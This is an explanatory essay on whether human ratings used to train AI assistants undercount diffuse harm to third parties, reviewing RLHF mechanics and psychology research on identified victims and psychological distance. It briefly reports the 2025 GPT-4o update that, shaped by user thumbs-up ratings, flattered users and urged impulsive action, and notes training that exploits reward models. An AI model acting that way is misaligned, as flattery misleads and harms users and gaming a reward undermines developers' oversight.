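# Do Human Ratings of AI Responses Undercount Harm to Third Parties? Psychological Distance and the Identifiable-Victim Effect

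## How do ratings shape an AI assistant, and whose interests do they record?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their output. Companies use it to turn a language model, a program that predicts how a text will continue, into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers requests in a way people like. In the most common form, a person reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Training on many thousands of these choices makes the model more likely to give the kind of response that people pick.

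The rater is the person who picks between responses, and may be a paid contractor or an ordinary user. The asker is the person who makes the request and receives the response. Good advice to an asker can still harm third parties, meaning anyone the response affects other than the asker and the company that provides the assistant. Psychologists have reported that people give more help to one identified victim than to victims they know only as a number, and that they feel less concern for people who are more distant from them. If raters share these habits, their choices may give too little weight to harm spread thinly across many absent people. This is a hypothesis, and most of the evidence for it comes from neighbouring fields. Judging it first requires understanding how ratings influence a model.

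### From a choice to a trained model

A language model is first pretrained on a very large body of text, which teaches it to continue a passage plausibly and little else. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that had only been pretrained, named George W. Bush and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, online gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

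That further training is called post-training, and RLHF is now only one part of it. Developers also train models to imitate good answers, and they reward correct solutions in fields such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Ratings matter most where no such check exists, as with advice on how to get a medical appointment.

The standard account of the method is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to sample requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each request from best to worst. The team split each ranking into pairs, so four responses gave six comparisons and nine gave 36. They used these pairs to train a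 reward model, a second network that takes a request and a response and outputs a single number. The higher the number, the more likely raters are to prefer the response.

The link between the numbers and the raters' choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If the reward model gives response A the score r_A and response B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

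Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the formula gives 1/1.37, or 0.73, so about 73 of 100 raters should pick A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same answer, because only the difference counts. If the scores are equal, the formula gives one half.

Training uses the same formula to infer the scores from the raters' choices. It adjusts the reward model to make those choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the rater's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, so a surprising choice changes the scores more. If 73 in 100 raters pick A, the average penalty is smallest when the gap between the scores is almost exactly 1.

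So the gap measures how reliably raters pick A over B, not how much better A is for anybody. A rater who finds A slightly worse and a rater who finds it appalling both vote for B. Some developers ask how strong the preference is, but Lambert reports that common practice is to reduce the answer to a winner and a loser. Meta used preference strength to train Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale. When only the winner and loser are kept, a grave harm counts for more than a trivial one only if it changes more raters' votes.

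In the last step, the assistant writes responses to new requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring responses more likely. No human takes part at this stage. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 requests without human labels. They also added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because without one, training produces responses that the reward model scores highly but people don't like.

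The size of that penalty determines how much of the raters' disagreement is reflected in the assistant's answers. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting odds of A over B by exp((r_A − r_B)/β), where β is the weight on the penalty. Suppose the gap is again 1 and the model at first gives A and B equally often. With β at 0.5, the odds become 7.4 to 1, and the assistant gives A 88% of the time. With β at 0.1, they pass 22,000 to 1. Real training only approximates this, but the effect is in the same direction, so raters who split 73 to 27 can produce an assistant that almost never gives the minority's answer. If the minority picked B because they were thinking of third parties, their concern may have almost no effect on what the assistant does.

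Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, surveyed public documents on six families of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found that several later projects use a simpler method called direct preference optimisation. This method trains the assistant on the chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Because it still relies on pairwise comparisons, a slant in them would carry over to the assistant.

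This training has a large effect on a model. Ouyang and colleagues found that raters preferred responses from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those from the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

### Helpful, honest and harmless

In 2021 Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic proposed judging AI assistants by whether they are "helpful, honest and harmless". Chalkidis found that every developer in the survey still follows these criteria in some form, often with "truthful" in place of "honest". In the definitions that Ouyang and colleagues adopted, a helpful model helps users solve their task, an honest one does not fabricate information or mislead, and a harmless one causes no physical, psychological or social harm to people or the environment. Askell's team chose the words because they were simple and memorable, but conceded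 that they were somewhat subjective. When another Anthropic team collected ratings in 2022, it mostly let its raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues criticise this policy in *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (2025) as an abdication of ethical judgement.

The phrase "people or the environment" includes third parties, but in practice harmlessness is defined more narrowly. The items that Chalkidis collected from the developers' documents include bias, offensive language, sexual and violent content, private data, unqualified medical advice, cyberattacks and help with weapons. Several of these protect third parties, some of them from catastrophe, but they are mostly things that a reader can recognise in the response itself. Nothing on the list resembles polite, lawful advice that makes some strangers wait a little longer. Dahlgren Lindström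 and colleagues similarly object that raters judge examples of harm out of context, whereas many documented harms arise from how people and institutions use a system. They also point out that Askell's team had already seen that a response may help one party and harm another. A rater can see this conflict without knowing how to resolve it, and some developers avoid asking raters to resolve it by collecting judgements of harm separately from judgements of helpfulness.

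### Who supplies the ratings

Paid raters remain part of the process even for the newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) states that the company engages workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Lambert describes a data contract of about $500,000 as a small one. Such a contract might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, after the buyer and the vendor have agreed on long instructions that cover many corner cases.

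AI companies mostly keep the identity of these raters secret. OpenAI published some facts about the contractors who rated responses for InstructGPT. By Chalkidis's account, 53% lived in South-East Asia and 17% in the United States, and three quarters were under 35. The companies' later documents contain almost no such information, and some of the most recent omit how the companies use human ratings, or whether they use them at all. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) likens building a preference dataset to conducting a survey, in which a narrow or opaque choice of respondents can bias the results.

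Users also rate responses, by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or by choosing between two responses on the screen. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how such ratings can affect a model. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a further reward signal. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. Other changes in the update may have contributed, but the company judged that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and had probably strengthened this behaviour.

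When users rate responses with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the rater is also the person who asked. These ratings are the clearest case of recording the asker's interest, because third parties never see the conversation and so can't rate it. OpenAI's other checks would not necessarily have caught a diffuse harm, meaning one that is small for each person but spread over many. OpenAI wrote at the time that the safety tests able to block a launch dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users, a group that doesn't include someone who just wants to see a doctor sooner.

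The remaining source is the AI judge, a language model that does the rater's job. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues cite an estimate that ranking responses this way costs a tenth of what human raters cost. Lambert reprints an influential set of instructions for an AI judge, written for a test of chat assistants called MT-Bench. The judge must pick the assistant that "answers the user's question better" and consider qualities such as relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity. The instructions mention nobody but the user. Other instructions can cover more than the user's interests. Anthropic pioneered training in which a model judges responses by a written list of principles, a "constitution", and the 2026 Anthropic document names the values in Claude's constitution as the aim of all post-training. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of today's preference data comes from people and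 how much from AI judges. Lambert writes that the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as an advantage worth guarding, even though academic work has found that synthetic data perform about as well.

All these judgements end up in one score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling comparisons from many raters does not recover a neutral human preference, and that a reward model can behave like a hidden social welfare function, the economists' term for a rule that combines different people's interests into a single ranking. Raters' interests enter the score directly. Askers' interests enter when askers rate responses themselves or when a rater imagines their needs. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method fitted the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, which was "clearly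 not representative" of everyone the models would affect.

Third parties have no set place in the rating procedure. Harm to them counts only if a rater happens to consider it or if the instructions to the rater or the judge include it. Raters may well object to a response that helps one person at the expense of others, since they are members of the public and have been third parties themselves. How strongly they object depends on psychology.

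### The clinic example

In a hypothetical case, someone facing a long wait for a medical specialist asks an AI assistant how to be seen sooner. Response A advises booking at several clinics, keeping the earliest appointment and cancelling the others late. Response B advises joining one clinic's cancellation list to get a call when another patient cancels.

Response A probably works better for the asker. It also takes up appointments the asker will never use, and a clinic that learns of a cancellation at the last moment may not fill the slot, so other patients wait slightly longer. Suppose A is worth 1 unit more to the asker than B, but leaves each of 500 waiting patients 0.01 units worse off. The patients together lose 500 × 0.01 = 5 units, so choosing A over B produces a net loss of 4. These figures are made up for illustration, and the units measure how well or badly things go for people,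 not a reward model's scores.

No single patient loses more than a hundredth of what the asker gains, and most would never notice the loss. A is the worse response only because it affects more than 100 patients. With exactly 100, the gain and the loss would cancel out, and with fewer, A would be the better response. This comparison adds up gains and losses across people, which is itself a moral assumption, though a common one.

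A rater who sees this pair can only choose A or B, and cannot ask for something better, such as advice to book widely and cancel promptly. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, the reward model learns to score A 1 point higher than B. Training then pushes the assistant towards A and, to the extent that it generalises, towards similar advice for other askers. The data include neither the 500 patients nor the 5 units.

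A rater who thinks only of the asker will choose A, and one who adds up the effects on everyone will choose B. A rater might also notice the patients, feel sorry for them and still choose A, because a hundredth of a unit feels like nothing however many people bear it. The usual question, "which response is more useful?", doesn't mention the patients. Which response would a rater choose when asked that, and why?

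## Do people care more about an identified victim than about statistical ones?

In the clinic example, the asker is one person with a request, while the 500 patients appear only as a number. The identifiable-victim effect, a well-known idea in psychology, gives a reason to expect that the patients will count for less. It is the reported tendency to give more help to a specific, known victim than to unknown or statistical victims, who are known only as part of a number of people expected to be harmed. Charities and journalists embraced the finding, but most of the larger studies since then have not found the effect.

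### Schelling's girl and four explanations

The idea goes back to a 1968 essay by the economist Thomas Schelling. He imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas, and predicted that the public would flood the post office with small coins. He then imagined a report that, without a sales tax, Massachusetts hospitals would deteriorate, with a "barely perceptible increase in preventable deaths". He thought few people would shed a tear or reach for their chequebooks. The hospital case resembles diffuse harm, since nobody could tell which patients had died because there was no tax.

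For almost thirty years the evidence was mostly anecdotal. The usual example was Jessica McClure, a toddler who spent 58 hours trapped in a Texas well in 1987 and whose family received more than $700,000 in donations. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, reported what they believed was the first systematic study. They pointed out that a victim like Jessica differs from a statistical one in at least four ways. She is more vivid, because newspapers print her picture and interview her parents. Her death is certain unless somebody acts, whereas statistical deaths are only probable. She is the entire group at risk. People decide whether to help her after the accident, when it is easier to feel responsible.

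Jenni and Loewenstein tried to separate these causes by writing pairs of scenarios that differed in one respect. They asked 127 people how important it was to act in each. Vividness made no difference. An injured young secretary on her way to visit her parents got no more support than an anonymous "person". Deaths that were certain seemed more important than deaths that were only probable, but only when people rated the scenarios separately. Respondents thought it slightly more important to act before the danger struck than after it, which was the opposite of the prediction.

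Only the share of the group at risk had a consistent effect. One scenario described a programme that would save all 25 people who die each year at a particular highway interchange, and another described a programme that would save 25 of the 50,000 who die on American roads. Of the 86 people who rated the two separately, 44 rated the interchange programme higher and 13 rated it lower. A second study, with 121 visitors to Pittsburgh airport, found a difference in the same direction, but it fell just short of statistical significance. Vividness again had no clear effect, even with a realistic news story and a photograph.

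Jenni and Loewenstein concluded that the whole effect might come from the share of the group that people can save. They also noted that the choice of group is often arbitrary. A rater could think of the 500 patients in the clinic example as everyone on the waiting list or as a tiny fraction of the country's patients.

### The experiments behind the effect's reputation

Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, doubted that this was a complete explanation. The effect of identification is hard to test because a name or a face also conveys information, and people may respond to that information. They therefore used the weakest identification they could devise, in which someone has already determined who the victim is but the giver learns nothing about that person.

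Their first experiment was a laboratory game with 76 students. Players who had kept their $10 stake could share it with a player who had lost theirs. Some drew the loser's number from a bag before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. They learned nothing about the person from the number, yet those who drew it before deciding gave $3.42 on average, and those who drew it afterwards gave $2.12.

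The second experiment took place in airports and shopping centres around Pittsburgh. The researchers paid 234 people $5 for a survey and then handed them a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds homes for needy families. The letter described four families and said either that the charity had already chosen which of them would get the next house or that it would choose later. People gave $2.93 on average when the family had been chosen and $2.33 when it had not, a difference at the threshold of statistical significance. A follow-up survey of 42 students found no difference in sympathy or felt responsibility between the two letters, so the cause of the gap in donations remained unclear.

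*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2006) reports the best-known comparison. Experimenters approached people on a Pennsylvania campus, paid them $5 for an unrelated survey and gave them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. One version showed a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali facing severe hunger. The other gave statistics about food shortages affecting millions of people in Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia. In the first study, people who saw only the appeal gave an average of $2.83 for Rokia and $1.17 in response to the statistics. In the third, the averages were $2.38 and $1.14.

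Even these results were less consistent than people often assume. In the fourth study, which first put people into a calculating or an emotional frame of mind, the type of victim made no significant difference overall. In the first study, people did not report significantly stronger feelings about Rokia than about the statistics, although the usual explanation for the effect is that an identified victim arouses stronger feelings.

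Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, asked whether the effect depends on there being only one victim. They told 247 students at the Hebrew University about either one sick child or eight, whose lives depended on a drug that would cost 1.5 million shekels, then about $300,000. The total was the same in both cases. The students then said how much they would give. Their average answers, in shekels, were:

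| What the students knew | One child | Eight children |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 47 | 44 |
| Age | 26 | 47 |
| Age and name | 73 | 45 |
| Age, name and picture | 84 | 43 |

Identification raised the sums for one child but not for eight. The data are noisy, as the low figure for age alone suggests. Only the version with a picture differed reliably from the version with no details. A second study, with 112 students, found the same pattern, and the single pictured child caused the most distress.

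Both of these studies used hypothetical donations. In a third, 78 students could give real money, including the ten shekels they had just earned. They gave an average of 6.37 shekels to a single identified child and 3.22 to an identified group of eight. This is evidence for a single-victim effect, a preference for helping one person over a group. Because this study included no unidentified victims, it could not test whether identification itself increases real donations. Kogut and Ritov also cautioned that the result might not hold for other victims, since theirs were attractive young children from the students' own society.

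### What larger studies found

In a 2016 meta-analysis, Lee and Feeley combined 41 results on the identifiable-victim effect and found an average correlation of r = .05 between identifying a victim and helping. That is a difference of roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. A random donor who had seen an identified victim would give more than a random donor who had not about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The gap in Small and Loewenstein's laboratory game was about six times as large. Lee and Feeley found the effect mainly under favourable conditions, such as a request for money for a photographed child who lives in poverty and bears little blame for it.

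Even r = .05 may be too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalysed Lee and Feeley's data with a Bayesian method that tries to correct for this. According to Feldman's signed peer review of another team's study, the corrected average was r = .002, and the data were about 15 times more probable if the effect did not exist than if it did. The three studies best able to detect a small effect had all found almost nothing, including one with 12,802 participants and a correlation of .004.

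Replication Index's blog post *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that this kind of correction pulls an estimate towards zero twice. It starts from an assumption about how large a real effect is likely to be, then averages the result with a model in which the effect is exactly zero. An estimate near zero therefore does not prove that there is no effect. This is a fair warning about the reanalysis, but it does not apply to the new experiments, which also found no effect.

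Maier and colleagues ran one of these themselves, repeating the comparison between Rokia and the statistics with hypothetical donations. FORRT's entry on *Sympathy and callousness*, in an online atlas of replications, lists it as the only replication of that work and as a failure. The type of victim explained practically none of the variation in donations (partial eta squared = .000, 95% CI [.000, .003]), compared with .06 in the first study by Small and colleagues. The upper end of the interval corresponds to a correlation of about .05. The replication is therefore hard to reconcile with an effect as large as the original one, but it is consistent with one as small as Lee and Feeley's average.

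In 2019, Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study, and they published the results in 2024. They recruited 2,003 Americans online and kept 1,835 after exclusions. Participants imagined having just earned $5 and said how much of it they would give to one sick child or to eight, with or without names and pictures. Neither the number of children nor their identification reliably affected donations or reported distress, and the two factors did not interact. The $5 limit weakened the test, because answers averaged about $3 and many people therefore had little room to give more to a child they favoured.

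Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, had already found that the two Rokia appeals differed in more than whether they identified a victim. Only Rokia's appeal had a photograph and explained how a donation would help. It also told a story about a child, while the statistical appeal listed facts about adults as well as children. Any of these differences could have produced the gap in donations.

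Hart and colleagues gave 1,085 Americans a text about either one girl, Rokia, or "girls across the East African country of Kenya", in otherwise identical words. The text appeared with a child's photograph, a map or no image. Participants said how much of a possible $50 prize they would donate. The number of victims had no significant effect on donations, feelings, support for aid policies or willingness to volunteer. An earlier experiment with 924 people, which compared one poor mother with five and with millions, also found no significant effect. Both studies could reliably detect only effects of about .11 or more, twice the average Lee and Feeley found.

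The evidence on whether people help one victim more than several is more divided than the evidence on identification. *Helping one or helping many*, a meta-analysis of 95 samples with 13,259 people, found that larger groups of victims tend to receive less help. But a meta-analysis can inherit bias from the published studies it combines, and several recent experiments cast doubt on this finding. Feldman lists a 2022 study by Moche and colleagues that found only weak effects in Israel and Sweden, and their 2023 study, in which three adults attracted more help than one. Feldman discloses that some may see his failed replications as a conflict of interest, and writes that he entered the field hoping to find a solid phenomenon.

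### Real money, pictures and different people

Many of the failed studies used imaginary money, which may partly explain why they found no effect. People may feel little for a victim when nothing is at stake, a possibility Small and Loewenstein raised when their follow-up survey found no difference in sympathy. But imaginary money can't be the whole explanation, because two of Kogut and Ritov's original studies also used it and did find an effect.

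*Giving (in) to help an identified person* (Vu, Molho and colleagues, 2023) tested whether identifying a victim increases giving, using real payments in two studies with 3,671 people in total. Each participant chose between two options that set a payment for themselves and a donation for a real child in need. One study repeated Small and Loewenstein's manipulation, in which the researchers had either already selected the child or would do so later. The other gave some participants the child's name, age, gender, nationality and photograph. Neither kind of identification increased giving when participants could see how their choice would affect the child.

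Vu and colleagues did find that unidentified children received less when participants had to click a button to learn how their choice would affect the child than when the consequences were on the screen from the start. This result may be closer to a rater's position than the comparison between identified and unidentified victims, since a rater who sees only two pieces of advice must also make some effort to find out who would be harmed.

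Vu and colleagues had a large sample but divided it between two studies with four conditions each. If the groups were about equal, each test of identification included roughly 900 people. Detecting a correlation of .05 four times out of five takes about 3,100 people. The results are therefore strong evidence against effects of the original size, but much weaker evidence against a very small one.

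The most recent assessment supports this conclusion. *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* (Lake, 2026) describes a July 2026 working paper in which René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam checked which findings about charitable giving hold up when other researchers test them again. About 60% of replications reached the same conclusion as the original study. The findings on matched donations and direct requests held up, but the identifiable-victim effect failed to replicate in field experiments and in a registered report, a study whose plan a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. That report may be the one by Vu and colleagues, in which case the two verdicts are not fully independent. The field experiments matter more here because they tested ordinary donors with real money, so the complaint about imaginary money doesn't apply to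 them.

Another defence is that the newer studies made their victims less vivid. Majumder's team slightly distorted the original photographs to make the children unrecognisable, which may have weakened the response. But Vu and colleagues showed a photograph and gave personal details, and Hart and colleagues tested photographs separately from text. Vividness also cannot explain Small and Loewenstein's results, because the givers knew nothing about the victims.

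The participants have changed too. Most of the original studies recruited people on or near a campus, and an experimenter gave them an envelope. The replications mostly used Americans who answer surveys online for pay, and Hart and colleagues concede that distractions at home can reduce sympathy. Donors may also have grown used to appeals that feature a single child, since the early research encouraged charities to write them, though nobody has shown that this explains the failures. Whatever the reason, the effect disappears among people who judge text on a screen for pay, with none of their own money at stake. Raters work in much the same way, so the effect is a poor basis for predictions about them.

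### How much the effect can support

The identifiable-victim effect is very unlikely to be as large in general as first reported. A small effect may exist, perhaps for a photographed child in need, and it is still unclear whether people help one victim more than several. If identifying a victim shifts donations by a tenth of a standard deviation or less, it would rarely decide which of two AI responses a rater prefers.

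The asker in the clinic example is also weakly identified. A rater sees no face or name, so the asker is more like the numbered player in Small and Loewenstein's game than like Rokia. Vu and colleagues found no effect at that level of identification. However, the failed replications do not show that people properly account for the number of victims. Someone who gives the same amount to save one child or eight has no preference for the single child, but has still ignored the number of lives.

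In almost all of this research, participants decide whether to give money or support a rescue to relieve suffering they did not cause. A rater who chooses the advice to book several clinics and cancel late endorses a small harm to other patients for the asker's benefit. Many people think it worse to cause harm than to fail to help, so they might object to such advice even if they would give nothing to a charity for patients. Or they might dismiss the harm because each patient loses so little. We cannot tell from donation experiments which reaction is more likely.

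One scenario in Jenni and Loewenstein's airport study comes closer. A person is trapped in a collapsed car park after an earthquake, and traffic on a nearby highway might shake the rubble. Closing the highway would slightly reduce the danger to the victim but would divert about 230,000 cars a day and add an hour and a half to the average commute. Some respondents read only that there was a victim, others read a personal description, and others also saw a photograph. Support for closing the highway did not differ reliably among these groups. The study varied only what respondents knew about the victim, not the number of drivers or what respondents knew about them, so it cannot show whether respondents gave too little weight to the drivers' lost time.

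## Does distance in space, time or relationship make harm count for less?

The 500 patients in the clinic example would seem distant to the rater even if they had names and photographs. The rater has never met them, may live in another country, and can only guess whether the delay will happen. Psychologists use the term "psychological distance" for how far something seems from oneself, here and now, in space, time, social closeness or likelihood.

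Two claims about such distance are easy to confuse. The first is that people picture distant things in more abstract terms, and the second is that they care less about people who are distant from them. The first could help explain the second, since a patient pictured only in abstract terms may arouse little feeling. But either could be true without the other, and the evidence that people care less is much better than the evidence that they think more abstractly.

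### Does distance make thinking more abstract?

The claim about thinking comes from construal-level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed from the late 1990s onwards. A construal is the way a person represents something in their mind. The theory predicts that people think more abstractly about things that are further away in time or space, less likely to happen, or connected with people less like themselves. For example, it predicts that a year before a friend's wedding, people will think of well-dressed guests and the couple's love for each other, while the day before, they will think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel.

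The usual measure is the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire that lists 25 everyday activities and offers a concrete and an abstract description of each. For "locking a door", the concrete description is "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one is "securing the house". The score is the number of abstract descriptions a person chooses. In 1998 Liberman and Trope gave 19 of these activities to 32 people. Those who imagined doing them next year chose more abstract descriptions than those who imagined doing them tomorrow, by 0.92 standard deviations. In 2006 Fujita and colleagues found a gap of 0.55 standard deviations among 68 students in New York, who imagined moving to an apartment either 3 miles or 3,000 miles away. Hundreds of experiments have tested the theory, and a 2015 meta-analysis found a medium-sized effect.

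A far larger test found almost no effect. In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2025) report experiments by 78 laboratories with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. They closely repeated the 1998 and 2006 studies. They found no suitable study to repeat for social closeness or likelihood, so they adapted the same designs. In the table, d is the difference between the far and near versions in standard deviations. A positive d means that distance made people's choices more abstract, as the theory predicts.

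| Distance | What participants imagined | Original d | New d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing things tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | Living near their own city or near a distant one | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social closeness | Someone like or unlike themselves doing things | – | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend with a move that had a 95% or a 5% chance of happening | – | 0.03 |

Only the effect of time was both in the predicted direction and distinguishable from zero, and it was barely distinguishable (95% CI [0.003, 0.16]). It amounted to an extra third of an abstract answer out of 19. The other two positive figures could easily be due to chance. Participants easily noticed the distances. When the team showed them the near or far version of an experiment they had not taken part in, they rated the far version 1 to 2 standard deviations more distant.

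The negative figure for social closeness came from a flaw in the questionnaire, so it is not good evidence against the theory. A 24-year-old British woman, for example, might have imagined either Hannah, 26, who shared several of her interests, or Paul, 44, who shared none. Participants chose more abstract descriptions for the person who resembled them. Separate tests showed that people find the abstract descriptions more flattering, so participants were probably just being kinder to the person like them. Once the researchers adjusted for how positive each description sounded, the effect shrank to 0.006.

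All four experiments used this one questionnaire, which covers only part of what the theory means by abstraction. Scores change a lot when researchers tell people to think abstractly (d = 1.42), so the questionnaire should have been able to detect a sizeable effect of distance. Calderon and colleagues (2026) call the results a critical challenge for the theory.

The problem extends beyond two famous studies. The *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly selected published studies with 2.5 times as many participants, 6,513 in total. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average correlation was below .10 (about a fifth of a standard deviation). A typical replication had about 325 participants and could easily miss an effect that small, so the audit is better evidence against large effects than against small ones.

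If distance barely changes how abstractly people think, abstract thinking can't be the main reason for any neglect of distant people. But people might still neglect them because they feel loyal to friends, expect favours in return, or like some people more than others. None of these reasons depends on construal-level theory, and neither do the experiments that measure concern directly.

### What people will give up for someone less close

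*Social Discounting* (Jones and Rachlin, 2006) measured how much money people would forgo so that somebody else could have $75. *Real and hypothetical rewards in self-control and social discounting* (Locey, Jones and Rachlin, 2011) explains the procedure. Participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them, from their dearest friend or relative at number 1 to someone they barely know at number 100. They then choose between $75 for themselves and $75 for, say, the tenth person, and the choice is repeated as the amount for themselves falls to $65, then $55, and so on down to nothing. The amount at which they switch to giving the money away shows how much they value the other person's $75.

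A simple formula describes the typical switching points:

v = V / (1 + kN)

V is the reward, N is the recipient's rank on the list, v is the amount the giver will forgo, and k sets how steeply concern declines. In one set of data that Locey and colleagues reproduce, k was 0.05. By the formula, the giver would then forgo 75/(1 + 0.5), or $50, for the tenth person to receive $75, and 75/(1 + 5), or $12.50, for the hundredth person to receive it.

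This curve is a hyperbola, which falls quickly among friends and relatives and then flattens out. The main alternative was an exponential curve, v = V × exp(−kN), which with the same k would make $75 for the hundredth person worth only about 50 cents. According to *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses*, the hyperbola fitted Jones and Rachlin's results better. So people give near-strangers much less weight than friends, but still give them some.

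The money in these early experiments was imaginary. Locey's team therefore asked 40 students to bring the names and postal addresses of people at five positions on their lists. Half of the students knew that the experimenter would pick one of their choices at random and post a real money order to them or to the other person. The value of k was 0.065 with real money and 0.052 with imaginary money, which was not a significant difference. With so few students the comparison proves little, but a later preregistered meta-analysis, *Social discounting and anti-/pro-sociality*, also found no evidence that real money changes the result, and it supported the hyperbolic curve.

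Unlike the identifiable-victim effect, social discounting has held up well in other researchers' tests. *Generalizability is not optional*, a 2019 cross-cultural study, counted more than 50 published studies over ten years that document it, including a preregistered direct replication. In China, *What Makes You Generous?* reports a k of 0.074 for people raised in cities and 0.044 for people raised in the countryside. At those rates, a reward for the tenth person on the list keeps 57% and 69% of its value, respectively.

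In the 2019 study, researchers also adapted the task for poor communities in Bangladesh and Indonesia where few people can read. Social distance had no independent effect on generosity there, although it did among Americans. The researchers concluded that problems with the method could not alone explain this result. This matters for ratings because companies recruit raters in many countries. But most contractors who rate AI responses can presumably read well and use a computer, so they may have more in common with the usual study participants than with villagers in Bangladesh.

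As in the donation experiments, though, giving up money is unlike approving a harm. *Social discounting of pain* comes closer. Participants chose whether they or another person would suffer pain. In half of the choices their own pain would be worse, and in the other half the other person's would be. Someone who cared equally about both would choose pain for the other person half of the time. For the closest person on their list, participants did so only 40% of the time, so they sometimes took the worse pain themselves to spare the other a milder one. The figure was 50% for the fifth person and 57% for the forty-fifth. Concern again declined with social distance, but participants favoured themselves only modestly even over a distant acquaintance, and the confidence interval for the 57% figure (50% to 64%) included the 50% expected from equal concern.

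Part of the apparent effect of time may also be an effect of social distance, because people who will live in the future are strangers. Law, Amormino and colleagues (2026), in *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, tested this with 5,801 undergraduates from 12 countries. Students who discounted rewards less steeply, whether for other people or for their own future selves, cared more about future generations, and discounting for other people was the better predictor. The study compared students without changing how distant others were from them, so it can't show what causes concern for the future. Still, it suggests that how close people feel to others matters more than when those others live.

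### Physical distance and the duty to help

Philosophers have long argued about whether people owe more to a stranger nearby than to one on another continent. It is hard to tell whether distance itself affects how obliged people feel, because nearby cases usually differ from distant ones in other ways too. Someone who finds an injured cyclist on their street can see the injury, may belong to the same community, and can be fairly sure of being able to help. A donor to a hospital abroad has none of these advantages. If people feel more obliged to the cyclist, any of these differences could be the reason.

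Nagel and Waldmann (2013), in *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, tried to separate distance from the factors that typically go with it: how directly a person learns of a victim's need, whether the two belong to the same group, and how effective the help would be. Across five experiments, they found that distance by itself did not influence people's judgements. On this evidence, distance alone should not make a rater in Manila feel less obliged to patients in Manchester. But the rater would still learn nothing directly about the patients and have little idea whether choosing the other response would help them.

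These experiments were about helping, and distance might work differently when people decide whether to cause harm. PsyPost's *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas* describes two studies of cases in which harming one person would save more people. Participants were more willing to accept the sacrifice when they perceived more distance, even in the second study, where the action was always the same. Closeness also made negative and moral emotions stronger.

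There are two ways to apply this to the clinic example, with opposite predictions. If distance weakens the reluctance to hurt people, a distant rater should accept the harm to the patients more easily and choose response A. If distance instead makes people concentrate on totals, the rater should notice that the patients together lose more than the asker gains, and choose B. The stronger emotions at close range fit the first reading somewhat better, but both readings predict the same choice in these dilemmas, because the harm always fell on the few and the benefit went to the many. In the clinic example, the harm falls on the many patients and the benefit goes to the one asker.

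### Harm as a by-product

The harm to the patients is also indirect. The asker books appointments and cancels them, and the patients wait longer as a side effect. In 2002 the psychologists Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron reported that people judge indirect harm less harshly than direct harm, even when the outcome is identical.

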